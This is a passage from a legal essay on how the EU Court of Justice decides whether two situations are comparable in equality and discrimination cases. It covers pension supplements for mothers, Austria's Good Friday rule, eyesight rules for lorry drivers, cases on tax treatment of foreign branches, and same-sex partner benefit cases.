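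If the payment had been meant to help with the cost of a new baby, the fathers would have been in a comparable situation to the mothers, because they also had a new baby.

The Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion in *Griesmar* (C-366/99, 2001). French civil servants who were mothers received an extra year of service for each child in their pension calculation. The state refused this credit to Griesmar, a judge with three children, because he was a man. France also cited disadvantages to women's careers, but the Court found that the credit was tied to bringing up children and not to maternity leave. The Court recalled in *WA* that mothers suffer more of the career damage because they generally do most of the child-rearing, but that a man who has brought up his children and suffered the same damage may be in a comparable situation.

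Both measures concerned mothers and their careers, but the results differed because one compensated for an absence only women could have, and the other for work either parent can do.

WA, a Spanish father of two daughters, received a permanent incapacity pension of €1,603.43 a month. Spanish law added a supplement to the pensions of women who had had at least two children, biological or adopted: 5% for two, 10% for three and 15% for four or more. A mother in his position would have received about €80 a month more. He died while the case was pending, and his wife continued it.

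Under the statute, the supplement's purpose was to reward women for their "demographic contribution to social security", in effect for producing future contributors. The Court rejected this in one sentence, noting that men's contribution to demography is just as necessary as women's. In answer to a written question from the Court, the Spanish government said the supplement was also meant to narrow the gap between men's and women's pensions, which arises partly because women interrupt their careers to raise children. The social security institute supplied statistics showing the gap.

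The Court did not dispute the statistics. It said that the supplement was intended, at least in part, to protect women as parents, and that men can be parents too. Following *Griesmar*, it held that a general difference between the pensions of women and men did not prevent mothers and fathers from being comparable as parents, and it found direct sex discrimination.

The Court did not ask whether WA had looked after his daughters or lost earnings by doing so, and Spanish law did not set either condition for mothers. A woman received the supplement even if she had had her children before her first job or had never taken time off. The Court relied on these facts, and on the inclusion of adoptive mothers, when it rejected Spain's attempt to use a separate exception for the protection of maternity. They also make the supplement very different from Renault's payment, which a woman received only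 when she went on leave.

### Spain's second attempt

Agence Europe's *Invalidity pensions in Spain* (2023) describes a further judgment (C-113/22) on the first supplement, about fathers who applied for it after *WA*. Spain had already replaced that supplement in February 2021 with one expressly aimed at the gender gap in pensions and open to men on certain conditions. Two fathers challenged the new version, and the Court ruled on it in *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Décima)* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), in joined cases C-623/23 and C-626/23 (*Melbán* and *Sergamo*, both invented names).

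A woman with a pension and at least one child received the new supplement automatically, unless the other parent established a better claim to it. A man also had to be a widower with a child entitled to an orphan's pension, or else show that a birth or adoption had affected his career and have a lower pension than the mother. To show this effect for a child born before 1995, he needed more than 120 days without social security contributions between nine months before the birth and three years after it. For a later child, the earnings on which his contributions were based had to be more than 15% lower in the two years after the birth than in the two years before.

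The father in *Melbán* had a pension of €1,637.08 a month and, according to the referring court in Pamplona, had looked after his two children. The institute refused him the supplement because the gap in his contributions was too short. The children's mother had a pension of €2,790.99 and received the supplement of €56 a month without having to show a gap.

Spain argued that mothers usually do the caring and their careers suffer for it, so the law presumed this of mothers and let a father prove that his family was different. The Pamplona court also saw a more basic argument for Spain, that if the purpose was to make up for the economic effects of women's historical role as carers, perhaps men were not in the same situation and there was no discrimination to justify.

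The Court of Justice accepted that the measure's aim was to reduce the gender gap by compensating mothers for damage to their careers. But it said that men and women who have looked after their children can suffer the same damage, so they may be in a comparable situation, even if far more women than men look after their children. Spain had directly discriminated by setting conditions for one sex only.

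Spain also invoked the EU Treaty rule that allows positive action, meaning specific advantages that make up for the disadvantages of one sex in working life. As in *WA*, the Court replied that extra money at retirement does not solve the problems women face during their careers. In *El Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea declara que el complemento* (2025), the Spanish trade union confederation CCOO regretted the ruling and called for the directive to be amended.

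### Good Friday

*Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) (C-193/17), the Austrian case about Good Friday, depended on how to describe a religious holiday. Achatzi worked for a private detective agency and belonged to none of the four churches whose members had Good Friday off. Members who worked that day were paid double. Achatzi worked on Good Friday in 2015 and claimed the €109.09 in extra pay that a member would have received.

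The Austrian courts disagreed about comparability. In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, Bobek (2018) recounts that the first court thought the situations were not similar and dismissed the claim, but the appeal court found direct discrimination. The Supreme Court was unsure and referred the case. It described the rule's purpose as letting members of the four churches practise their religion on a day of special importance to them without having to arrange leave with their employer.

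Bobek set out three possible comparators, which *Religious holidays for the non-religious*, a case note on the judgment, matches with the parties' positions.

| Comparator | Whom to compare with the favoured church members | Position taken by | Is Achatzi comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Employees for whom Good Friday is the most important religious festival of the year | In essence, the Austrian government | No |
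| Intermediate | Employees with an important religious festival that is not already a public holiday | In essence, the European Commission | Only if his beliefs include such a festival |
| Broad | All other employees who work on Good Friday | The Court | Yes |

The Court chose the broad comparator because the law required only that an employee be a formal member of one of the churches. The employee did not have to attend a service or even feel obliged to. Members could spend the day resting, as Achatzi might have wanted to, and they were paid extra if they worked. For these purposes, a Methodist who worked on Good Friday was in the same situation as a colleague who belonged to none of the churches.

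The extra pay made the case easier. The case note considers a hypothetical law giving members of the four churches only an unpaid day off. It concludes that such a law would still discriminate, because it would cover members who do not observe the day and leave out believers from other churches who do. It also concedes that this view of a religious holiday may leave out its social and cultural side. Many people who never go to church, for example, would object to working on Christmas Day.

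Even the first step of the formula, identifying the measure, was open to argument. Austria had 13 public holidays for everybody, of which 11 had some connection with Christianity, including two connected exclusively with Catholicism, the majority religion. The Good Friday rule may seem to give Protestants something that Catholics already had if the measure is the whole calendar, but it looks like a bonus for belonging to a church if the measure is only the paragraph on Good Friday and the pay attached to it. The Court compared employees under the Good Friday rule, and considered Austria's argument about minority religions only at the justification stage, where it rejected the argument.

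### When the purpose repeats the distinction

Austria's narrow comparator shows a basic weakness in the formula. Anyone defending a rule can describe its purpose as giving the benefit to exactly the people who get it. If the purpose of the Good Friday rule is to honour the festival of the four churches, only their members have the relevant feature, and Achatzi fails at the fourth step because he isn't a member, which is what he was complaining about. The same argument works for any law. For example, if a supplement's purpose is to reward the demographic contribution of women, every man is in a different situation by definition.

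Westen's circularity problem recurs here at an earlier stage, because the purpose formula takes its standard of relevance from the measure itself. When that measure is being challenged, the defendant may end up supplying the test used to judge it.

The Court has avoided this circularity by not accepting such descriptions as they stand. In *WA* it removed women from the stated purpose and asked who contributes to demography. In the 2025 case it asked who looks after children and loses earnings as a result. *Abdoulaye* does not fit well with a general rule, drawn from these cases, that a purpose may not mention the protected characteristic. The Court there accepted Renault's purpose even though it referred to maternity leave, which is closely tied to sex.

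A better explanation of the difference is that Renault's purpose can be checked against something other than the list of people who were paid. The women had been away from work, the absence could cost them raises, and Renault paid them on condition that they took the leave. The stated reason was worship in *Cresco* and damaged careers in *WA*, but neither law required recipients to have worshipped or suffered any damage. When the terms of a measure don't follow its stated purpose, the Court is entitled to suspect that the purpose is only another way of describing the favoured group.

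This check rules out the easy versions of the circular defence. It also makes comparability depend partly on how well a measure serves its aim, which is normally a matter for justification. The check doesn't help much where the terms fit a purpose that is itself objectionable. If Austria had paid only employees who attended a Protestant service on Good Friday, the terms would have matched the aim closely, but a Catholic who went to Mass that afternoon would still have had grounds for complaint. To recognise that complaint, a court must decide that the aim should have been worship in general, which it cannot do by examining the terms alone.

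### Several purposes at different levels

Measures often have more than one purpose. In *WA*, the supplement is variously described as a way to ensure that mothers have enough to live on, to reward having children, to reduce the pension gap, and to protect women as parents. Each description makes different features relevant to the comparison, and the Court gave no rule for choosing among the descriptions.

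Closing the gap between men's and women's pensions is the hardest of these purposes to reconcile with the result. Suppose that men's pensions average €1,500 and women's €1,000, and that everyone has two children. The gap is €500, or 33.3% of the men's average. A 5% supplement for women alone raises their average to €1,050 and cuts the gap to 30%. If men receive the 5% as well, the averages become €1,575 and €1,050, and the gap returns to 33.3%. If the measure is meant to close the gap, paying men as well defeats that purpose, which makes it odd to call the two groups comparable.

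Under the purpose of compensating parents for damaged careers, on the other hand, a father with a damaged career is an obvious recipient.

The terms of the 2021 law supported both readings. The supplement was to end once the gap between men's and women's new retirement pensions fell below 5%, even though some mothers would still have lost earnings to childcare. That clause is hard to explain unless the legislature cared about the averages. But a woman without children got nothing, however low her pension, so the legislature cared about parenthood too. The Court included both concerns when it described the aim as closing the gap through compensation for childcare, but it used only the compensation part to choose the relevant feature. That choice is defensible and suits a directive that gives rights to individuals, though Spain also had reasonable grounds for relying on the pension gap instead.

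How generally a court describes the purpose matters as much as how many purposes it considers. As a rule, the more general the purpose, the more people are comparable and the more often the defendant has to justify the difference in treatment. All emitters are comparable if the purpose is to protect the climate, but only large ones are if it is to launch a manageable market. Similarly, the whole Austrian workforce is comparable if the purpose of a holiday is to give employees rest, but only part of it is if the purpose is to give believers time for worship, and only a small minority if it is to mark Good Friday. The Court seems to prefer fairly general descriptions, at least in these cases, though *Abdoulaye* is an exception.

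### Who decides what the purpose is

Four bodies may have a view on the measure's purpose: the legislature that passed the law, the employer that applies it or has a rule of its own, the national court, and the Court of Justice. In a preliminary reference, the division of labour between the two courts should partly settle whose view prevails. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on the purpose of an EU directive, as in *Arcelor*. The purpose of a Spanish or Austrian statute is a question of national law, so one would expect the national court to decide it.

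In *WA*, though, the Court asked the Spanish government about the measure's purpose and then recast the answer in its own terms. In *Cresco*, Austria's Supreme Court had stated the purpose clearly, but the Court gave more weight to the law's formal conditions. In the 2025 case, it took the aim from the case file and the wording of the statute. In *Abdoulaye*, where the purpose was a private employer's, the Court held only that the payment was lawful "where" it was designed to offset the disadvantages of leave, and left the French tribunal to check that it was.

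The most likely reading of these cases is that the respondent proposes a purpose, the national court reports it, and the Court of Justice tests it against the terms of the measure and may restate it. None of the judgments states this as a rule. A national judge who does not want to refer the case to the Court of Justice therefore has little guidance on how far to trust the purpose a government or employer claims for its measure.

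Purposes also change over time. According to the case note on *Cresco*, the Good Friday right dates from the 1950s and reflects the political influence that certain churches had then. By 2015, their members may have wanted something different from the day. Spain first cited the pension gap as its reason during the litigation in *WA*, which might seem suspicious. But the fathers won again after the legislature wrote that reason into the preamble of the 2021 law, so the lateness of the explanation can't have decided *WA*.

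### Why the Court keeps the test

The purpose test lets a court draw up a short list of relevant features for each measure, including kinds of measure that nobody had thought of when the directives were written. It also excludes features that are real but irrelevant, such as the competition between steel and plastics. A fixed list would make decisions easier to predict, and the four factors for comparing jobs in equal pay law work tolerably well because every case is about wages for work. But factors such as skills and effort don't help a court compare a steelworks with an aluminium smelter, and the CO2 emissions that matter in that comparison are irrelevant to who should have Good Friday off.

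Judging comparability by purpose is also good at exposing pretexts, because the respondent has to name a purpose that the claimant can then test. Austria said that it was protecting religious freedom, and Bobek, in a passage that *Religious holidays for the non-religious* quotes, doubted that "being paid double one's wages for not worshipping on Good Friday" served this aim. McCrea (2019), a law professor at University College London, points to another mismatch with that aim. Members of the four churches got a full 24 hours of rest, while people of other faiths could claim only the time they needed for their rites.

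In the Spanish cases, the supplement did not match the pensions it was meant to raise. In *Melbán*, the supplement went to the parent whose pension was already over €1,100 a month higher than the other parent's. The test doesn't require proof of bad faith. Spain may have sincerely wanted to help women whose careers had suffered, but its law also paid women whose careers had not suffered and refused men whose careers had.

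A careful respondent can learn from this and write a measure's terms to fit the purpose it intends to plead. Sometimes that would also remove the discrimination. The Madrid court in *Sergamo* wondered whether Spain could have paid the supplement to whichever parent had the lower pension, regardless of sex. Mothers would presumably have received most of the money, and the father in *Melbán* would have qualified without having to show how many days he had been out of work.

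## Comparability and justification

A respondent with a reason for treating two people differently can usually use it to argue either that their situations were not comparable, or that they were comparable but the difference in treatment was justified. The emissions figures in *Arcelor*, for example, could have supported either argument.

A removal firm might hire only men because men can, on average, lift more than women. It could argue that men and women are not in comparable situations for heavy lifting. Or it could accept that they are comparable and argue that the job requires strength. Both arguments rely on the same biological difference, but the firm would have to prove very different things for each.

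### What depends on the choice

Comparability and justification differ in who bears the burden of proof. A claimant must establish, among other facts, that the situations are comparable before the burden shifts to the respondent. *The Essence of the Fundamental Right to Equal Treatment* (2019), an article in the *German Law Journal*, notes that the burden also shifts in this way under the EU Treaty's own rules on equal pay and nationality. If the evidence about lifting leaves the court undecided, the woman loses if the issue is comparability, and the firm loses if it is justification. Comparability is partly a value judgement, which nobody can prove as they would a date, but the claimant still bears the risk of failing to persuade the court.

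Courts test proportionality at the justification stage. To decide comparability, a court asks whether a difference between the two situations matters to the purpose of the measure. To decide justification, it also asks how much the difference matters and whether a less harmful rule would have worked. A removal firm defending a hiring rule, for example, would have to explain why it didn't ask each applicant to lift a 40-kilogram crate.

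The same applies to costs. Suppose older drivers cost a company €5 more per shift to insure, and the company pays them €50 less per shift. If the extra cost makes older and younger drivers incomparable, the company never has to explain the other €45. It would have to explain that €45 at the justification stage, where even the €5 would be doubtful. In *Fuchs and Köhler* (C-159/10, 2011), a case about compulsory retirement, the Court held that budgetary considerations cannot in themselves be a legitimate aim for age discrimination.

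Finally, the law may not allow the justification. The removal firm discriminates directly on grounds of sex, so it has no general defence of justification and must rely on the exception for genuine occupational requirements. That exception is unlikely to help, because the job requires strength and some women are strong enough. If a court accepted average differences in strength as proof that men and women are not comparable, it would in effect give the firm the general defence that the legislature chose not to provide.

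### A lorry driver with one good eye

In April 2010 a German court took away Wolfgang Glatzel's driving licence for drunk driving. Later that year the local authority gave him a new licence for cars and motorcycles, but not for lorries of more than 3.5 tonnes. He could see only hand movements with his right eye, but had full visual acuity of 1.0 with his left eye and with both eyes together.

EU law required lorry and bus drivers to have a visual acuity of at least 0.8 in the better eye and 0.1 in the worse one. Car drivers needed only 0.5 with both eyes together, and in "exceptional cases" those who fell short could still get a licence by passing a medical examination and a practical test, an option lorry drivers did not have. A new directive still allows exceptions for individual car drivers, according to the *Briefing paper Driving Licence Directive 2025* (2025) by ECOO, a European body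 for optometrists and opticians.

The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court heard expert evidence and concluded that Glatzel should have his lorry licence. People with one weak eye from birth learn to judge distance without it. The minimum of 0.1 was meant instead to let a driver who suddenly lost sight in the good eye stop at the roadside using the other. The court thought that someone with a normal field of vision could do this with peripheral sight, and that such losses were extremely rare. It asked the Court of Justice whether the rule was compatible with the Charter.

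In *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014) (C-356/12), usually called *Glatzel*, the Court considered disability discrimination under Article 21 separately from equality before the law under Article 20. The Article 21 complaint was that the rule excluded people with one weak eye, and the Article 20 complaint was that car drivers could ask for an individual examination while lorry drivers could not.

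On disability, the Court turned to justification without first asking whether Glatzel was comparable to a driver with two good eyes. It did not decide whether he had a disability, because it thought the rule could be justified even if he did. Bot (2013), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bot delivered on 18 July 2013*, had argued that he did have one, because his condition kept him out of a common occupation even though it hardly affected his daily life.

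The Court upheld the eyesight rule after considering whether it served a general interest, was necessary and avoided imposing an excessive burden. It relied on a 2005 report by a working group of eyesight experts. The group had found that the old minimum of 0.5 for the worse eye was no longer warranted, but that the greater responsibility of lorry and bus drivers was a reason to require a "spare eye". The legislature then lowered the minimum to 0.1. The experts admitted that research was scarce, and the Court held that the legislature could give priority to road safety while the science was uncertain. On complex medical questions, the Court would intervene only if the legislature had made a manifest error or misused or clearly exceeded its powers.

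The Court dealt with Article 20 in six paragraphs. The legislature had divided drivers into two groups by vehicle size, number of passengers and the resulting responsibility. The Court said that the vehicles' size, weight and manoeuvrability "justify" different conditions for a licence, and that the drivers' situations were therefore not comparable, which ended the claim. It spoke of justification without asking whether the difference was proportionate.

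### The same facts as a question of justification

In *Glatzel*, the Court could easily have found the two groups comparable. The eyesight rules were meant to protect road safety, and a car driver and a lorry driver who both fail the standard may each be able to show that they can drive safely. The Court treated the size of the vehicle as decisive, although in *Arcelor* it had refused to treat the amount of CO2 that way, even though larger emitters do more damage. If the Court had followed *Arcelor*, the EU legislature would have had to justify the lack of an examination for lorry drivers.

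| Issue | Comparability, as the Court decided it | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to persuade the Court | Glatzel | The EU legislature |
| Relevance of the vehicle | Lorries are bigger and harder to handle | The same facts, as reasons for stricter rules |
| Less harmful alternatives | The Court did not consider them | Why an individual examination would not work for lorries |
| Effect on the driver | The Court did not consider it | Why safety outweighs the loss of an occupation |

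The legislature would have had reasonable answers. Bot pointed out that accidents with lorries and coaches are generally more serious, and that long hours on the road tire their drivers and affect their sight. A practical test cannot easily reproduce the sudden loss of an eye at speed. However, the Bavarian court had expert evidence that drivers like Glatzel could stop safely, and licensing authorities already ran individual tests for car drivers. The legislature would also have had to defend the weight limit, since a person may sit the test to drive a van just under 3.5 tonnes but not a lorry just over it.

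The legislature would probably still have won, because the Court allowed it so much discretion on medical questions. But the Court would have had to explain why an individual examination was not good enough, and it never did. It reviewed the level of the threshold under Article 21 and left the question of individual examination to Article 20, where its finding on comparability meant it did not have to answer.

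An Ontario court reached the opposite result on similar facts, according to *Bus Driver with One Eye Wins Drivers’ License Case*, by the Canadian law firm Baker Law. Di Cienzo, a driver, challenged a regulation that denied a class of bus licence to everyone with only one eye. The court accepted that road safety was a pressing aim, but objected that the regulation allowed no exemption based on a driver's actual abilities. It found that the ban discriminated on grounds of disability and went further than necessary. The decision shows that the question about individual testing can decide a case when a court has to answer it, but not that Glatzel should have won, since Canadian law differs from EU law and the vehicle was a bus.

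### Kokott's proposal and the tax cases

In *Nordea Bank Danmark A/S v Skatteministeriet* (C-48/13), Advocate General Juliane Kokott (2014) proposed abandoning the comparability test in tax cases about freedom of establishment, the right of a company to set up in another member state. Under the Court's case law, a country may tax a company with a foreign branch more heavily than one with a domestic branch only if their situations are not objectively comparable or an overriding public interest justifies the difference. Kokott had applied the comparability test herself, but she argued that the Court had not applied it consistently and that it was unclear what made two situations objectively comparable. She wanted the Court to consider the differences between the situations as possible justifications instead.

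Kokott (2019) returned to the idea in *Skatteverket v Holmen AB*, arguing that all situations are comparable in some respect, since even apples and pears have something in common. Westen's argument against equality begins with the same claim, but Kokott used it to make governments give reasons for the distinctions they draw.

*Nordea Bank* illustrates what a government may have to prove. A Danish bank's branches in Finland, Sweden and Norway lost money every year, and between 1996 and 2000 the bank deducted about 204 million kroner (€27 million) of these losses from its taxable income in Denmark. In 2000 the banking group closed the branches and moved part of their business to sister companies that Denmark could not tax. Denmark then added the losses back to the bank's taxable income, which it would not have done for a branch in Denmark.

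The Court kept the comparability stage in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber), 17 July 2014* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014). It said that foreign and domestic branches are in principle not comparable for rules against double taxation. But Denmark had made the two comparable for the deduction of losses by taxing the foreign branches' profits, so it had to justify treating them differently. Denmark argued that companies might deduct a branch's losses there and then sell the branch to a foreign affiliate once it became profitable.

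The Court accepted this aim but found that the rule went too far, because Denmark already taxed any gain on the transfer at market value. If a branch loses 100 and the bank then sells it at a gain of 60, the bank has deducted 100 and pays tax on 60, so its net deduction is 40, the amount it actually lost. If Denmark also adds back the 100, the bank has 60 of taxable income from a business on which it lost money. If the Court had stopped at its general statement that foreign and domestic branches are not comparable, Denmark would have kept the extra tax.

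In *Aures* (C-405/18, 2020), the Court stopped at comparability. Kokott (2019) advised the Court on the case in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 17 October 2019*. A company had moved its management from the Netherlands to the Czech Republic and wanted to deduct from its Czech tax a loss it had made before the move. The Court held that its situation was not comparable to that of a company that had made its loss while resident in the Czech Republic, because the Czech rule was meant to preserve the division of taxing powers between countries and to stop companies deducting the same loss twice.

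Denmark had also relied on the division of taxing powers, but as a justification, and lost because its rule was too broad. In *Aures* the same concern helped to decide comparability, so the Court did not have to ask whether a narrower rule would have been enough, such as a Czech rule refusing only those losses that the company had already used in the Netherlands.

*The Comparability Analysis of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, an article in *EC Tax Review*, calls the denial of comparability in *Aures* exceptional. It criticises the Court for following no clear line on comparability, which makes its decisions hard to understand and leaves taxpayers uncertain about the law. *Nordea Bank* and *Aures* do differ. In *Nordea Bank*, Denmark had taxed the branches while they made their losses, whereas in *Aures* the Czech Republic had no power to tax the Dutch company when it made its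 loss. That may be a good reason for different results, but it doesn't explain why the Court should consider the reason at one stage in *Nordea Bank* and at another in *Aures*.

Kokott's proposal to drop the comparability stage is harder to apply to direct discrimination under the directives. In tax cases, a government can plead any overriding public interest, so it could still raise a relevant difference as a justification. A respondent accused of direct sex discrimination can rely only on the listed exceptions or, sometimes, argue that sex was not the reason for the treatment. Renault could not have argued that about its payment to women on maternity leave in *Abdoulaye*, so without a comparability stage the payment would have needed a specific exception to be lawful. Courts might then stretch the exceptions or allow a general defence, and either could weaken the ban on direct discrimination.

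### Rebalancing, and the need for a threshold

Robin Allen, an English barrister who has argued many leading discrimination cases, wants to keep both the comparison and justification stages but rebalance them to make equality law more effective. In *Making Comparisons in Equality Law* (2020), based on his Hamlyn Lectures, he says that an appropriate comparison is the key to resolving most disputes about equality.

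Allen's main historical example is equal pay. It is now broadly accepted, at least in theory, that men's and women's work can and should be compared, but he describes a long series of broken promises and opposing arguments that delayed this acceptance. He expects ideas about what is comparable to develop in other areas too, especially age discrimination, where he thinks the right comparison is far from settled.

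The history of equal pay is a good reason not to make the comparability test too demanding. A judge who thinks two kinds of work are obviously not comparable will dismiss the claim before anyone has to produce evidence for that belief. If the claim reached the justification stage, the employer would have to explain how the jobs differ and why that justifies the difference in pay.

Supporters of a comparability threshold usually reply that without one, legislatures would have to justify every legal distinction. Laws set different speed limits for cars and lorries, different tax rates for different incomes, and minimum ages for driving and voting. Article 20 of the Charter has no list of protected grounds, so anyone disadvantaged by one of these distinctions could demand that the legislature justify it in court. Judges would hear more cases and have to second-guess more of the choices that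 voters elect legislators to make.

This is a strong reply for claims under Article 20 alone, but a weaker one for claims about sex or ethnic origin, because the list of protected characteristics already excludes most legal distinctions. A low threshold also doesn't mean that legislatures will often lose. In *Arcelor*, the EU had to explain why it had left out plastics and aluminium, and the Court accepted the explanation. Courts could sensibly compromise by rejecting a comparison only when the difference clearly makes the claim irrelevant to the measure's purpose, and leaving questions of degree to justification. The size of a lorry in *Glatzel* would then have been a matter for justification.

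### Why courts draw the line differently

How high a court sets the threshold depends partly on how far it thinks judges should control legislation. Petersen (2025), in *Equality and its discontents*, compares courts in Europe, the Americas and Singapore and finds that they apply similarly worded equality clauses in very different ways. He describes four models:

- Under equality as non-discrimination, courts look closely at distinctions based on suspect characteristics such as race, and claims about other distinctions rarely succeed. Most common law countries follow this model, including Canada and the United States.
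- Under equality as reasonableness, which is widespread in continental Europe, courts apply a fairly strict test even without a suspect characteristic.
- Under positive equality, courts also require the legislature or government to take action to bring equality about.
- Under the deferential model, courts leave the meaning of equality largely to the legislature and the government.

Petersen doesn't think any model is best everywhere, since each has its own strengths and the right choice depends on a country's society and institutions. He warns that the models are approximations and that courts may combine them.

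The Court of Justice seems to use both the reasonableness model and the non-discrimination model. *Arcelor* is close to the reasonableness model, because the legislature had to justify a distinction between industries that was unrelated to any protected characteristic. *Glatzel* is closer to the non-discrimination model, because the Court gave the distinction between cars and lorries almost no scrutiny but reviewed the disability claim for proportionality. The Court quoted the same general principle of equal treatment in both cases, so the wording of the principle cannot explain the difference.

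Petersen's models explain less about the two eyesight cases. Both claimants relied on disability, which the Charter lists as a prohibited ground, and both courts reached the justification stage. The Ontario court insisted on individual assessment, while the Court of Justice deferred to the legislature on medical science. If a court considers a reason under justification instead of comparability, the respondent therefore has to explain it, but the court will not necessarily examine the explanation closely.

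### What the claimant gets

If a claimant wins, the comparator also determines the remedy. Levelling up requires what the Court calls a "valid point of reference", an identifiable favoured group whose treatment a judge can extend to the claimant.

*Milkova* (C-406/15, 2017) concerned a Bulgarian civil servant with a mental illness who lost her post when her agency cut its staff. Under Bulgarian law, employers needed permission from the labour inspectorate before dismissing employees with certain disabilities, but this protection did not cover civil servants. The Court left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the two groups were comparable, with particular regard to the purpose of the protection. If the difference in treatment breached the principle of equality, the Bulgarian court had to extend the protection to civil servants with the same disabilities, because the employees' rules were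 the valid point of reference.

Milkova could claim only the protection her comparators had, which required prior permission for dismissal but did not guarantee that they would keep their jobs. Similarly, if Glatzel had won his comparison with car drivers, he would have been entitled to an individual examination, not a lorry licence. His disability claim could have given him more, because without the 0.1 minimum he might have qualified on his existing eyesight.

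Sometimes a court finds discrimination but no favoured group whose treatment it can extend to others. EU Law Radar's *Case C-501/12, Specht* describes a Berlin civil servant whose seniority pay depended on the time since his 21st birthday. An older recruit could therefore start on higher pay than a younger one with the same experience. In 2014 the Court found age discrimination but no valid point of reference, because the rule applied to all civil servants on appointment and could disadvantage any of them. EU law therefore did not require Berlin to move everyone to the highest pay step. Civil servants who had lost money could still seek compensation, but only under the separate, stricter conditions for holding a member state liable for breaching EU law.

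Levelling up lasts only until the legislature adopts a new rule that treats both groups equally, and that rule may be less generous. After *Cresco*, Austria abolished the special Good Friday holiday and instead let every employee choose the date of one day of their existing annual leave.

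## Couples and gender recognition: how the baseline moved

In *Cresco*, the Court of Justice let everyone outside four churches compare themselves with the churches' members. The Court took much longer to let same-sex couples compare themselves with married ones. It refused that comparison in 1998 and 2001, left the question to a national judge in 2008 and made the comparison itself in 2013. The cases all concerned ordinary benefits, such as rail travel, allowances and pensions. Over much the same period, the Court also had to decide whether to compare a person who has changed gender with men or with women.

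### Two ways to compare Lisa Grant

Lisa Grant was a clerical officer at South-West Trains, a British rail company that gave travel concessions to its employees' spouses. The company's rules extended the concessions to an unmarried partner of the opposite sex after a "meaningful relationship" of at least two years. In January 1995 Grant applied for concessions for Jillian Percey, the woman she lived with, and the company refused. Wynn Davies of *The Independent* put the value of the concessions at about £1,000 a year.

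EU law at the time banned sex discrimination in pay but had no rule on sexual orientation, so Grant had to show that the company had treated her worse because she was a woman. She had an unusually good comparator in Mr Potter, her predecessor in the job, who had declared the same kind of relationship with a woman and got the concessions. Percey would have got them too if Grant had been a man.

In *Grant v South-West Trains Ltd* (C-249/96, European Court of Justice, 1998), the Court compared Grant, a woman living with a woman, to a man living with a man. It rejected the comparison with Potter, her male predecessor in the job, who had received travel concessions for his female partner.

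| | Female partner | Male partner |
|---|---|---|
| Male employee | Concessions (Potter) | None (the Court's comparator) |
| Female employee | None (Grant) | Concessions |

Grant, whose partner was a woman, compared herself with a male employee who had a female partner, so only the employee's sex changed. The Court compared her with a male employee who had a male partner, which changed the partner's sex as well. Since the company refused travel concessions to both women and men with same-sex partners, the Court held that its rule applied to men and women alike.

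In choosing a comparator, the Court kept "has a same-sex partner" constant, while Grant kept "has a female partner" constant. As with "matched" in the shop example, logic alone doesn't favour either description, and the Court didn't explain its choice.

The Court then asked whether EU law required employers to treat same-sex couples like opposite-sex ones. The EU had no rules requiring this, most member states gave same-sex couples few rights or none, and the European Commission of Human Rights did not regard their relationships as family life. The Court concluded that employers had no such duty and that only the legislature could change this. It never considered what the travel concessions were for.

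Two years earlier, in *P v S* (C-13/94, 1996), the Court had rejected an argument very like the one it accepted against Grant. An English employer had dismissed P, a transgender woman, after she said that she intended to transition. The UK argued that this was not discrimination because the employer would have dismissed a transgender man too, according to *The Application of the Comparator Approach by the CJEU in Gender Recognition*, an article by the Utrecht University law student van Kessel. The Court instead compared P with a cisgender man (a man registered as male at birth) and ruled in her favour. The arguments were alike because in both cases the employer could say that it treated a minority of women and the corresponding minority of men equally badly.

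Advocate General Elmer had advised the Court to find sex discrimination, and Grant and Percey celebrated his opinion at a news conference as a turning point. The Court did not follow his advice, which the trade union law firm Thompsons called unusual in its note *Grant v South West Trains Ltd European Court of Justice Case C-249/96*. According to the academic article *Grant v. South-West Trains* (2017), critics challenged the judgment on several grounds, including its consistency with *P v S*.

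### Registered partners and spouses

D, a Swedish official at the Council of the European Union, had a stronger claim to be comparable to a married employee. He had registered a partnership with another man in Sweden in 1995, and Swedish law gave that status the same legal effects as marriage, with some exceptions. The Council refused him the household allowance that the EU's staff rules granted to married officials.

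In *D v Council* (European Court of Justice, 2001) (C-122/99 P and C-125/99 P), the Court accepted that a registered partnership was different from the informal relationship in *Grant*. But it said it could not disregard "the views prevailing within the Community as a whole" when assessing comparability. Member states' laws varied greatly, and even the countries with registered partnerships regarded them as distinct from marriage. D was therefore not comparable to a married official, and the Council could continue to treat him as unmarried.

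Sweden and D had suggested a test based on purpose, arguing that the staff rules were meant to attract good recruits from many countries, which required compensating them for their actual family costs. The terms of the allowance gave this some support. Unmarried officials with dependent children received it, and the Council could grant it by special decision to anyone who "actually assumes family responsibilities". D's household costs didn't depend on how Greece or Italy classified his relationship. If the Court had judged comparability by the purpose of the allowance, as it had with subsidies in the 1970s, he would have had a good chance of winning.

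Soon afterwards, in 2004, the legislature revised the staff rules to treat registered partners like spouses on certain conditions (Tobler and Waaldijk 2009, *Annotatie Case C-267/06 Maruko*). By then Directive 2000/78 also prohibited discrimination at work based on sexual orientation.

Tadao Maruko was the first to win under that prohibition. His partner, a costume designer, had belonged to the German theatres' pension scheme since 1959. They registered a life partnership in 2001, and his partner died in 2005. The scheme refused Maruko a survivor's pension because it paid them only to spouses. At the time, Germany reserved marriage for opposite-sex couples and life partnership for same-sex couples.

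Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer thought that the pension scheme had refused Maruko because he was not married, so any discrimination was indirect and the scheme could try to justify it. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (European Court of Justice, 2008) (C-267/06), usually called *Maruko*, the Court held that the discrimination was direct if surviving life partners and surviving spouses were in comparable situations with regard to the survivor's pension. The Court did not use unmarried survivors in general as the comparator, although the scheme excluded them too.

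The Court left comparability for the referring Bavarian court to decide. That court had already said that German law was gradually aligning the two regimes and that they were comparable for this pension. In May 2008, a month after *Maruko*, however, a chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court found that life partners and spouses were not comparable for a civil servants' family allowance. In July 2009, another part of the same court held that public employees' life partners were entitled to equal survivor's pensions.

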